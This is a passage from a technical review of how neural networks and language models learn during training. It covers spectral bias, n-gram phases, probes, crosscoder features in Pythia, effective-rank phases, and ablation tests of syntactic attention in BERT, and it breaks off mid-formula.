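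The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the initial weights line up with the patterns so that the patterns don't compete. Simulations that started from small random weights still followed the solution closely. A nonlinear network trained on an artificial task with 32 items also followed it closely, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses the linear theory as a building block for analysing ReLU networks. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that nonlinear networks also learn in sequence, moving between saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. It proves a version of this only for two-layer networks learning a limited class of functions from random Gaussian inputs.

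### Simple functions first

One way to define a simple function is by its agreement with a linear classifier. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for:

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

Here I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's predictions F and the correct labels Y, which is how much knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y. The second term is how much F reduces that uncertainty when the linear classifier's prediction L is already known. If F adds no information about Y beyond L, the second term is zero and μ equals I(F; Y).

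On several two-category tasks, μ stayed close to I(F; Y) until the network was as accurate as the linear classifier. On one CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's success at that point, compared with 31 per cent for a random classifier that was equally informative about the labels. This comparison favours the linear classifier, because many linear classifiers do equally well on that task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network. It is still notable that any linear classifier matched it so well. As training continued, μ levelled off instead of falling, so the network kept what it had learned early. Nakkiran and colleagues also stress that a network can agree closely with a linear classifier without having a linear decision boundary.

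Another definition uses frequency, meaning how rapidly a network's output changes as its input moves, which is different from the fine detail that blurring removes from an image. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the lowest had an amplitude of 0.1 and the highest an amplitude of 1. If strong patterns were learned first, we would expect the opposite order, so frequency has an effect of its own.

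*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, in simplified networks, the time to learn a frequency k grows as k², so a frequency of 50 should take a hundred times as long as a frequency of 5. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that networks also learn lower frequencies first when trained with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of curvature as well as the gradient to choose each step, so ordinary gradient descent is not the only cause.

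The bias toward low frequencies has exceptions. The 2019 analysis shows that two-layer networks without constant offsets cannot learn odd frequencies, which rules out some very smooth functions. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a flower-shaped curve and found that the bias weakened as they added petals. Such a curve oscillates through the plane, so a function that changes slowly across the plane can change rapidly along the curve. Whether a pattern counts as low-frequency therefore depends on how the data lie in the input space.

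*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each category, so a smoother function is not always more accurate.

### Simple statistics first

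A network can also become more sophisticated without its function becoming more complex. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) shows this with a single neuron that separates two categories. The neuron's decision boundary is always a straight line, but its direction depends on different properties of the data at different stages of training.

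1. The weights first point along m, the difference between the two categories' average inputs.
2. They then turn towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance of the inputs within the categories.
3. Finally, higher-order statistics, which describe how more than two inputs vary together, correct the direction further.

For example, suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and the inputs are uncorrelated within each category, with variances of 1 and 9. The weights first point along (1, 1) and then along (1, 1/9), which gives less weight to the noisier input.

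Larger networks are too complicated for this calculation, so Refinetti and colleagues trained them on imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested them on real images. The simplest imitation matched only the mean and covariance of each category. For about the first 50 steps, a ResNet-18 trained on it was as accurate on real images as one trained on the real data. Networks trained on imitations from two kinds of image generator, which also captured some higher-order statistics, matched that accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps respectively. A network pretrained on ImageNet showed the same order, so random initial weights do not explain it.

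Equal accuracy shows that the networks did not yet need the missing statistics, but the one trained on real images might still have used them. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed the images of one category as little as possible to give them the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one convolutional network assigned over 40 per cent of these images to the category whose statistics they matched. Guessing would assign 10 per cent, and a network that still recognized the original objects would assign fewer.

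They also generated images that matched the means and covariances of the real data but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy on images that matched only the means peaked earlier, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. Both later declined, often to below chance. The decline was small on handwritten digits because the generated images still looked like digits. These tests are stronger evidence that networks trained on real data use simple statistics early, but the figure of about 40 per cent implies that means and covariances do not fully determine the networks' answers even then.

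| Study | What comes first | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Strong input–output correlations | Exact solution for linear networks |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Functions close to a linear classifier | Mutual information |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Functions with low frequencies | Frequencies in the network's output |
| Refinetti and colleagues | Means, then covariances | Training on imitations, testing on real images |
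| Belrose and colleagues | Means, then covariances | Training on real images, testing on altered ones |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The single neuron computes a linear classifier throughout training, so a measure of its function's linearity would not change as the neuron moves from using means to using covariances.

### From single words to longer sequences

In language, learning means before covariances corresponds to learning the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. Belrose and colleagues represent a text as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of a position and a token. An entry's average over many texts is the frequency of that token at that position. The product of two entries is 1 only if both tokens are present, so its average is the frequency of the pair. A sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram, or a unigram,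 bigram or trigram when n is 1, 2 or 3.

To find out when a model relies on bigrams, researchers compare its predictions p with the frequencies q with which each token follows the current one in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ q log(q/p),

is zero when the two are identical. Suppose "San" is followed equally often by "Francisco" and "Diego". A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of zero. One that uses the rest of the sentence to give "Francisco" 0.9 and "Diego" 0.1 has a divergence of 0.74 bits, even if it is the better predictor.

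*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) used this measure and found that models' predictions first moved towards unigram frequencies, then away from them and towards bigram frequencies, and finally away from those too. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen extended the sequence to longer n-grams. They analyzed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures other than the Transformer, and found the same phases in every model. Word frequency, n-gram probability and a word's similarity in meaning to its context explained up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour. Any good predictor will agree with n-gram frequencies much of the time, so this figure doesn't mean that the models are n-gram counters.

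The timing of the bigram stage depends on the measure. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that the correlation between Pythia's predictions and bigram and trigram probabilities peaks at around step 1,000, when *PolyPythias* also found the most agreement between seeds. But when Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia on artificial text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies, the loss reached an early low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. Using any wider context raises a model's loss on this artificial text, which may be why the bigram stage seems to end sooner there.

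*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) trained a small Transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it, and found that the model learned in stages. At first, the model ignored earlier tokens. Then both of its first-layer attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, focused on the previous token, and the loss reached a plateau. The loss fell again when one head shifted to the token two positions back. As in the linear theory, the gradient is close to zero at the plateaus.

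However, a model does not discard what it learned earlier. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions long after the full model has progressed beyond them. Their match to bigram frequencies peaked more than 2,000 steps after the full model's did, and they lay mainly in the MLP of the first layer. Larger Pythia models also regained their ability to predict the artificial text. After training step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss on bigram text began to fall over the course of each sequence, which suggests that the model was estimating the bigram frequencies from the sequence itself.

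Some patterns learned early may be harmful. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) studies persistent errors on BLiMP, a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and proposes that these errors come from predictions based only on the preceding token. It also describes an earlier study of ten models in which some learning curves were U-shaped, meaning that performance fell before it rose, so models do not always learn by adding one ability to another.

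### Comparing a language model with taggers

N-gram frequencies describe a model's predictions, while Saphra and Lopez (2019) studied when its hidden layers come to represent categories such as nouns and verbs. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, they trained a two-layer LSTM on English Wikipedia for 50 epochs. They also trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. The label was the word's part of speech, its category of meaning, or its topic, defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from. They then used SVCCA to compare the language model's activations at the end of each epoch with those of each fully trained tagger on the same text.

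Two language models trained from different seeds scored only about 0.64 when compared with each other, which served as a practical ceiling. Taggers trained on shuffled labels gave a lower baseline, which was above zero because they had still processed the same words.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger, less similar to the taggers for meaning, and least similar to the topic tagger. Its similarity to the topic tagger was the slowest to stabilize and stayed below the shuffled baseline. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model at first kept too little distant context to identify a topic, and learned to retain content words for longer as training continued.

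The evidence that the language model learned parts of speech before topic is fairly good, because both taggers were trained on the same Wikipedia text. The comparison with meaning is weaker because the taggers for meaning were trained on a different collection, which could have lowered their similarity to the language model. A higher similarity score also doesn't mean that the model learned a pattern earlier. In a position paper on training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, summarize the result as syntax emerging before semantics, which is broader than the original claim about parts of speech and topic.

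The upper layer settled slightly before the lower one, the reverse of the bottom-up order that Raghu and colleagues had reported for LSTMs. Saphra and Lopez attribute the difference to their much larger training set.

### What probes show over training

Saphra and Lopez also trained classifiers to read the labels directly from the language model's activations. The results hardly changed as the model improved, and Saphra and Lopez concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying how models learn. But their first checkpoint came after an epoch of 227 million tokens, or about 160,000 small updates, so they would have missed any rapid rise before then.

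A probe shows that information is available in a layer, but not that the network uses it. A probe's accuracy can also come from its own training. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn which label goes with which word even from an untrained network's activations.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured codelength as well as accuracy. Codelength is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, plus the number needed to describe the probe. A probe that needs a complicated rule has a longer codelength even if it is accurate. The paper compared each result with the same measurement at step 0.

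One study used 290 checkpoints of BERT models from five seeds. Half of the checkpoints came from new training runs that covered the first 20,000 of 2 million steps. Most probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The table shows the results for eight of the nine tasks. On the ninth, question answering, the probe did little better than guessing.

| Information | Course of the probe's score |
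|---|---|
| Parts of speech and topic | Above 90 per cent of the final score within about 10,000 steps |
| Categories of meaning | Similar, but more variable |
| Grammatical dependencies, and which expressions refer to the same thing | Converged at about 100,000 steps |
| Names of people, places and organizations | Still rising after 100,000 steps |
| Sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another | Early growth, then another small rise after 100,000 steps |

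Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that models acquire syntax rapidly after 0.5 per cent of training, or 10,000 steps. That describes parts of speech well, but the score for grammatical dependencies, which are more clearly syntactic, took about ten times as long to converge. Models learned topic and word meaning as early as parts of speech. They therefore seem to learn information that individual words reveal before information that depends on relations between words. This order fits the results better than one from syntax to meaning.

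This may also explain why topic was learned early here and late in the LSTM. BERT reads the words on both sides of each token at once, while an LSTM must carry earlier words forward in its memory. The topic labels also differed. One study used 20 online discussion groups and the other used 100 Wikipedia articles, and a few characteristic words may be enough to identify a discussion group.

The probes from different seeds followed similar curves but used different directions. At the same step, the angle between them was more than 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. For models with the same initial weights and slightly different training text, the angle was about 60 degrees. Separate runs can therefore acquire the same information at about the same time and store it in different directions, a possibility that *PolyPythias* had left open.

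## Following features and circuits through language-model pretraining

Researchers have begun to follow individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint and to test which ones the model uses. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a plural noun, that the model represents as a direction in a layer's activations. A linear probe, by contrast, tracks only categories that researchers have labelled in advance, and a similarity score reduces a whole layer to one number. A CKA of 0.8 between two checkpoints could mean that the model gained features, lost features, or changed the size or direction of existing ones.

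### From autoencoders to crosscoders

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time. Researchers try to recover these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Xu and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how features emerge during training. But an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint has its own dictionary. As Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) point out in *Crosscoding Through Time*, this means features can't be compared directly across checkpoints, since feature 500 at one checkpoint need not correspond to feature 500 at the next. Researchers can match the directions afterwards, or start each autoencoder from the previous one's weights, but they may still lose track of a feature whose direction changes quickly.

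A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the method to Pythia as follows:

1. Run every checkpoint c on the same token x and record one layer's activations, a_c(x).
2. Multiply each checkpoint's activations by its own encoder matrix E_c, add up the results and an offset b, and apply a function σ that sets weak values to zero: f(x) = σ(Σ E_c a_c(x) + b), where the sum runs over the checkpoints. The list f(x) says how strongly each feature is active on this token.
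3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activations from that one list, using a separate decoder matrix D_c and offset b_c: â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c.
4. Adjust all the matrices to minimize

Σ ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ Σ Ω(fᵢ(x) · ‖d_c,i‖),

where d_c,i is the column of D_c for feature i, the double sum runs over checkpoints and features, Ω is a penalty on nonzero values, and λ sets its strength.

The length of d_c,i, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c. If the model has no direction for plural nouns at step 128, any nonzero decoder vector for that feature at that step would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks the vector towards zero. The table shows an invented feature in a two-neuron layer.

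| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| Step 128 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Step 2,000 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Step 143,000 | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 |

The feature appears between the first two checkpoints and then triples in strength. Its direction also changes, with a cosine of 0.8 between its last two vectors.

Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation of the norm by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. Probe error tended to be lower when the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder, which shares one dictionary across checkpoints, also reconstructed activations about as well as autoencoders trained on each checkpoint separately.

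### When features form in Pythia

They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for a layer of 768 neurons. Twenty of their 32 checkpoints came from before step 10,000.

Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Before that step, the model had mainly been learning the frequencies of single tokens and pairs. A typical feature's decoder vector before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its vector afterwards, and from then on it rotated slowly. Results were similar with two more seeds, a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, a different text collection for the crosscoder, and a run with only 16 checkpoints. In the first two layers of the 160-million-parameter model, however,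 most features were present from the start, so the change around step 1,000 applies to the layers above them.

Most features that emerged lasted for more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints, or 66 per cent, come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appeared in that period must be present at nearly all 21 to pass the 60 per cent mark.

More complex features tended to peak later, but only weakly. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with the time of the peak, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The pattern is clearer when specific types of feature are compared in the larger model. Features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that detect a repeated sequence, or that are active only in a particular kind of text,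 mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

### Which features a task depends on

A decoder norm shows that a feature exists, not that the model needs it. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". They compared each phrase x with an altered version x̃ that calls for the other verb form, and scored feature i by

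(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)) · ∂m/∂fᵢ,

where m measures the model's preference for the correct verb. If a plural feature has a value of 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit adds 0.5 to m, its score is 1.5. Because the slope can change between the two versions, they averaged it over ten points along the way.

Features for plural nouns became important first. Features for the phrase between subject and verb followed, and three of these were the largest contributor at different points in training. Because the importance scores are only estimates, the researchers also removed features and measured the effect. Removing a few tens of the top-scoring features destroyed the model's preference for the correct verb, while keeping only those features largely preserved it. Removing random features did far less damage, and keeping only random features preserved far less of the preference.

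On a harder task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features seriously impaired its ability to do this, but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it.

Bayazit and colleagues compared fewer checkpoints in more detail. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent between roughly steps 60 and 2,000. They trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints, at about step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would affect performance on the task. They then divided the size of each effect by the sum of that feature's effect sizes across the three checkpoints. The table gives these shares for four features.

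| What the feature detects | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word-piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on features for particular word-pieces, and later it relied on features for grammatical classes. The change in the last row doesn't appear in the accuracy curve, which had already levelled off by step 2,000. BLOOM showed a similar shift across languages. Its early features were often specific to one language, but by the end of training, languages in the Latin script shared many more of their ten most important features. Hindi shared few of its top ten with the other languages, and most of the shared features responded to punctuation.

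The shares use absolute values, so a feature that harms the task at one checkpoint and helps equally at another gets the same share at both. The descriptions in the left-hand column are human judgements based on the text that activates each feature most, and the researchers acknowledge that these judgements are partly subjective.

### Induction heads and changing components

An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, the head predicts "Smith". The usual mechanism takes two steps:

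1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at "Smith" that the token before it was "Mary".
2. At the second "Mary", the induction head looks for a position with that record, finds "Smith" and raises its probability.

The second step cannot work without the first, which fits the order in which Ge and colleagues saw previous-token and induction features arise.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that induction heads form abruptly and linked this to a jump in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change in the weights. Later results complicate both findings. The induction features in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model arose over tens of thousands of steps, although these were features in one layer, not attention heads. In-context learning also seems to start at more than one point in training. Belrose and colleagues found that the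 12-billion-parameter model began to infer pair frequencies from its context only after step 8,000. Singh and colleagues (2023) reported that in-context learning in Transformers can be transient, so a model that has it partway through training may not have it at the end.

An ability can also outlast the parts that perform it. In the smaller Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found three features that all detect long repeated passages and contribute to the induction task. Each existed for one unbroken period, with no overlap between them, and at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 exactly one feature represented this pattern. Tigges and colleagues (2024) described how circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together, similarly keep the same mechanism while their components change.

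But the handover between features may be partly due to the method. When the researchers varied the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the larger dictionaries split the pattern into more successive features. They suggest that the conditions that activate the feature gradually become more refined, and that a large dictionary has room to list each version separately. So when a crosscoder feature vanishes, it is worth checking whether a similar feature appears at the same step before concluding that the model has forgotten anything.

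Averaging can hide sudden changes in the loss as well. Suppose one type of example makes up 1 per cent of the data, and the model's loss on it drops from 5 to 1 within a few steps. The average loss falls by only 0.04, and a hundred such drops at different times would look like a smooth curve. In *Hidden breakthroughs in language model training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) search for these drops by grouping examples whose losses change in similar ways. Their method, POLCA, uses only the loss to date a change, whereas crosscoders are used to find changes in the activations. Ge and colleagues found with crosscoders that some features formed suddenly and others slowly, which fits the idea that a smooth loss curve can contain some abrupt events.

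### How much of a layer the predictions need

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) removed most of a layer's content and checked whether the model still made the same predictions, rather than detecting features. They studied seven models, including three from the Pythia suite, at eight checkpoints and six layers each. They split the activations into components using four standard methods, including singular value decomposition, and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, with a penalty on the total weight. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and tested it on 3,000 new sequences.

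The result depended on what the weights were meant to preserve. The table gives medians over the seven models. A reconstruction error of 1 equals the error from replacing every activation with its average.

| Aim of the weights | Total weight kept | Loss of accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the activations | 73.0 per cent | 0.37 points | 0.22 |
| Preserve what a simple added readout predicts | 83.4 per cent | 0.47 points | 0.27 |
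| Preserve the model's own predictions | 6.6 per cent | 0.80 points | 0.96 |

The model predicted almost as well as before with under 7 per cent of the weight, even though the reduced activations barely resembled the originals. Bernas and colleagues explain this by the sensitivity of the later layers, which varies with the direction of the error. A small error of size e in a direction with sensitivity s changes the predictions by about ½se². An error of 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 10 therefore changes them by about 0.05, ten times as much as an error of 1 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01. This is one reason CKA can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

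Despite their study's title, Bernas and colleagues state that they did not estimate the first checkpoint at which a set of components becomes sufficient, or follow the same component through time. They used one penalty strength throughout and reported how much the intervention changed the model's predictions at different checkpoints. The change was larger at later checkpoints in the Pythia models and smaller at later checkpoints in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in missing words. The Pythia trend may arise simply because an untrained model's predictions hardly depend on its input, so almost any set of components will preserve them.

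### Counting the directions in use

A coarser approach is to measure how many directions the activations occupy, without identifying the features. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* records the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 text sequences, finds their principal directions of variation, and calculates their effective rank, also called RankMe. It uses the formula that Diehl Martinez and colleagues applied to weight matrices, but with shares of the variance instead of shares of the singular values. Two directions with equal shares give 2, and shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give about 1.75. The two-neuron layer in the earlier worked example has singular values of 6 and 2, which give about 1.75, but its variances are in the ratio 36 to 4, which gives about 1.38.

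The paper also fits a curve to the variances, assuming the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2, a hundredth. A higher α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so α usually falls when RankMe rises.

Although the loss fell almost steadily, RankMe went down, up and down again in both OLMo-2 and Pythia models.

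| Phase | RankMe | Changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | The learning rate rises; outputs are repetitive and ignore the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions move closer to n-gram frequencies |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Agreement with n-grams levels off; factual answers improve |

Intermediate layers went through the same phases. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, later showed signs of further expansion and compression, so longer training runs may have more than three phases.

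### Memorization and task performance

The researchers measured memorization by comparing Pythia's probabilities for the answers to trivia questions with those of an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The stretch was five tokens or fewer in 89 per cent of cases, so the comparison mostly tests knowledge of short phrases. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose during the second phase, peaked near its end, and then stayed level or fell slightly.

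Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in the second and third phases. Accuracy on the trivia questions rose suddenly around when memorization peaked, and most of the gain came in the third phase. The paper attributes this gain to the use of longer contexts. It describes its findings as mainly correlational, and many other things change over the same period.

One of its experiments also makes it less clear what compression means. The researchers removed directions from the final representation and tested the models on SciQ, where guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

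| Directions kept | Pythia, 1 billion | OLMo-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8 | 97.0 |
| All except the top 10 | 84.9 | 96.6 |
| Only the top 50 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| Only the top 10 | 22.5 | 15.5 |

The paper concludes that a measure should include every direction, not just the largest. But RankMe weights directions by their variance, so it depends heavily on the few largest, and these models answered just as well with those removed. A fall in RankMe during the third phase may therefore reflect a change in directions that this task doesn't need.

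A small linear model reproduces all three phases when some classes are much more common than others and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are classes. Both conditions also hold for language models, whose vocabularies are far larger than their layers are wide, so they may explain why the phases occur. The linear model first separates the common classes, and its representation then spreads out as its predictions for them become more confident. Finally, it separates the rare classes, mostly by reusing its strongest directions, which concentrates the variance. The compression phase disappears if the classes are equally common or the representation has enough dimensions. If the model is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the representation expands and then levels off.

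### Changes after pretraining

Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, went through three stages of training after pretraining. RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers, and during direct preference optimization, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. RankMe fell during reinforcement learning, in which the model earned a reward for answers that a program verified as correct.

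The researchers connect the fall in effective rank to a narrower range of solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance per attempt solves a problem 15 per cent of the time in 16 attempts and 92 per cent of the time in 256, so the score at large k includes many problems that the model rarely solves in a single attempt. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its predecessor with 16 attempts and worse with 256. This result comes from one model on one test, and the effective rank may have played no part in the narrowing.

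The results of fine-tuning also depend on the starting checkpoint. When the researchers fine-tuned successive OLMo-2 checkpoints on one set of conversations, the checkpoints with more pretraining had a lower loss on similar conversations but a higher loss on a different set.

### Replications and disagreements

Other measurements support parts of this account. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) also reports an early collapse, in small Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 regardless of model size. The collapse usually began in the top layers and moved down, the reverse of the bottom-up order that similarity scores tend to show. Ge and colleagues measured how many of the layer's dimensions their features filled, and found a similar dip and recovery around the turning point at step 1,000. Bernas and colleagues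 compared only their first and last checkpoints, and found that a related measure of rank had fallen in 36 of 42 model-layer combinations. This is consistent with an overall concentration of variance, but comparing only those two checkpoints cannot reveal an expansion in between.

Rank can also fall as a model gets worse at a task. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) retrained a language model on time series and describes the changes in rank as consistent with the three phases. But as the model lost its ability to predict text, the effective rank of its activations on text fell from about 165 to 25. On the time series, rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late layers, a difference that an average over layers would hide.

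*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the effective rank of the output matrix tended to be higher in better models but did not guarantee good performance, and that it depended on settings such as the batch size. The rank of the final layer's activations, the quantity used to identify the three phases, varied very little with those settings and had little relation to the rank of the output matrix. A study that reports "effective rank" therefore needs to specify which matrix it measured. These findings weaken the case for using rank to choose between finished models, but they do not contradict the three phases, which concern changes within a run.

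RankMe also doesn't measure what the directions are used for. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tests whether the distances between inputs in a layer align more closely with the directions that the output matrix uses than with random sets of directions of the same size. Xu found that they did in seven Pythia models and three from other families, with peak scores 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random level. Xu also found that the alignment weakened during training in models with layers of at most 1,024 neurons (in Pythia, those up to 410 million parameters), while larger models kept it. RankMe rises and falls in the same way in the smaller and larger Pythia models, so the three phases alone would not have shown this difference.

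## Testing whether early structure causes later behaviour

At around step 1,000 of training, many features begin to form in Pythia models, predictions correlate most strongly with the frequencies of word pairs, and models from different seeds agree most often. Trott's *How a model got its weights* reports that the models also begin to separate the senses of ambiguous words at about that step. Timing alone can't show whether one of these changes causes another or whether they all follow from a shared cause, such as the learning-rate schedule.

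The same problem arises in much simpler settings. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani (2024) studied a model that learned to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. When its loss suddenly dropped, the model stopped copying the masked input and began to predict the entries correctly. Around the same time, its attention heads took on patterns suited to the task, and its hidden states began to encode relevant information.

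### Separating cause from coincidence

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers disable a component and measure how much performance falls. Trott and a colleague found two attention heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model that began to link an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, such as "lamb" to "marinated", just as the model got better at telling a word's senses apart. Disabling such heads at every checkpoint made no difference early in training. Later in training it reduced performance but did not eliminate the skill, especially in larger models, where several heads do similar work.

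Ablation shows whether a network uses a component at a given checkpoint, but not whether it had to develop that component, because it might have learned the same skill another way without it. To test that, researchers must change the component during training.

| Test | Result that would count against a causal link |
|---|---|
| Suppress the structure throughout training | The behaviour develops anyway |
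| Bring the structure forward or delay it | The behaviour appears at its usual time |
| Compare many runs in which the structure varies | The behaviour does not vary with it |

Rewinding a pruned network and temporarily blurring a network's inputs also intervene in training, but they affect everything the network learns during a period rather than one chosen structure. Olsson and colleagues ran a more targeted test for induction heads by altering the Transformer's architecture to imitate them.

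### Syntactic attention and grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, applied all three tests to BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. They trained a 12-layer model from three seeds and analyzed the first 300,000 steps. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialize in a grammatical relation. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another may link it to its verb. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measure it as follows:

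1. For each head and each word, find the other word with the highest attention weight in either direction. This is the head's guess at the word's grammatical parent, the word it modifies or depends on.
2. For each type of relation, choose the head that guesses best.
3. Calculate how often the chosen heads are right over all relations.

The study measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence ending in "himself". Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

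To date a sudden change in a score f, they looked for the step t with the largest increase in slope:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Suppose four successive checkpoints score 20, 22, 40 and 42. The gain after a checkpoint minus the gain before it is 16 at the second checkpoint and −16 at the third, so the formula selects the second, where the steep rise begins.

The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon after, while the loss was still falling. The researchers found the same order when they replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps. The jumps are therefore not an artifact of the scoring or of unusually large updates.

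Comparing finished models did not support a causal link. Across the 25 MultiBERTs runs, models with more syntactic attention did not have a lower loss or better grammar. But all 25 had presumably acquired the structure, so this comparison tests whether more of it helps, not whether a model needs it. The test is better when outcomes vary more widely. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models in 2025 and found that particular attention patterns correlated with how the models handled unfamiliar data.

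### Changing the timing of syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues then manipulated the structure by adding a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j).

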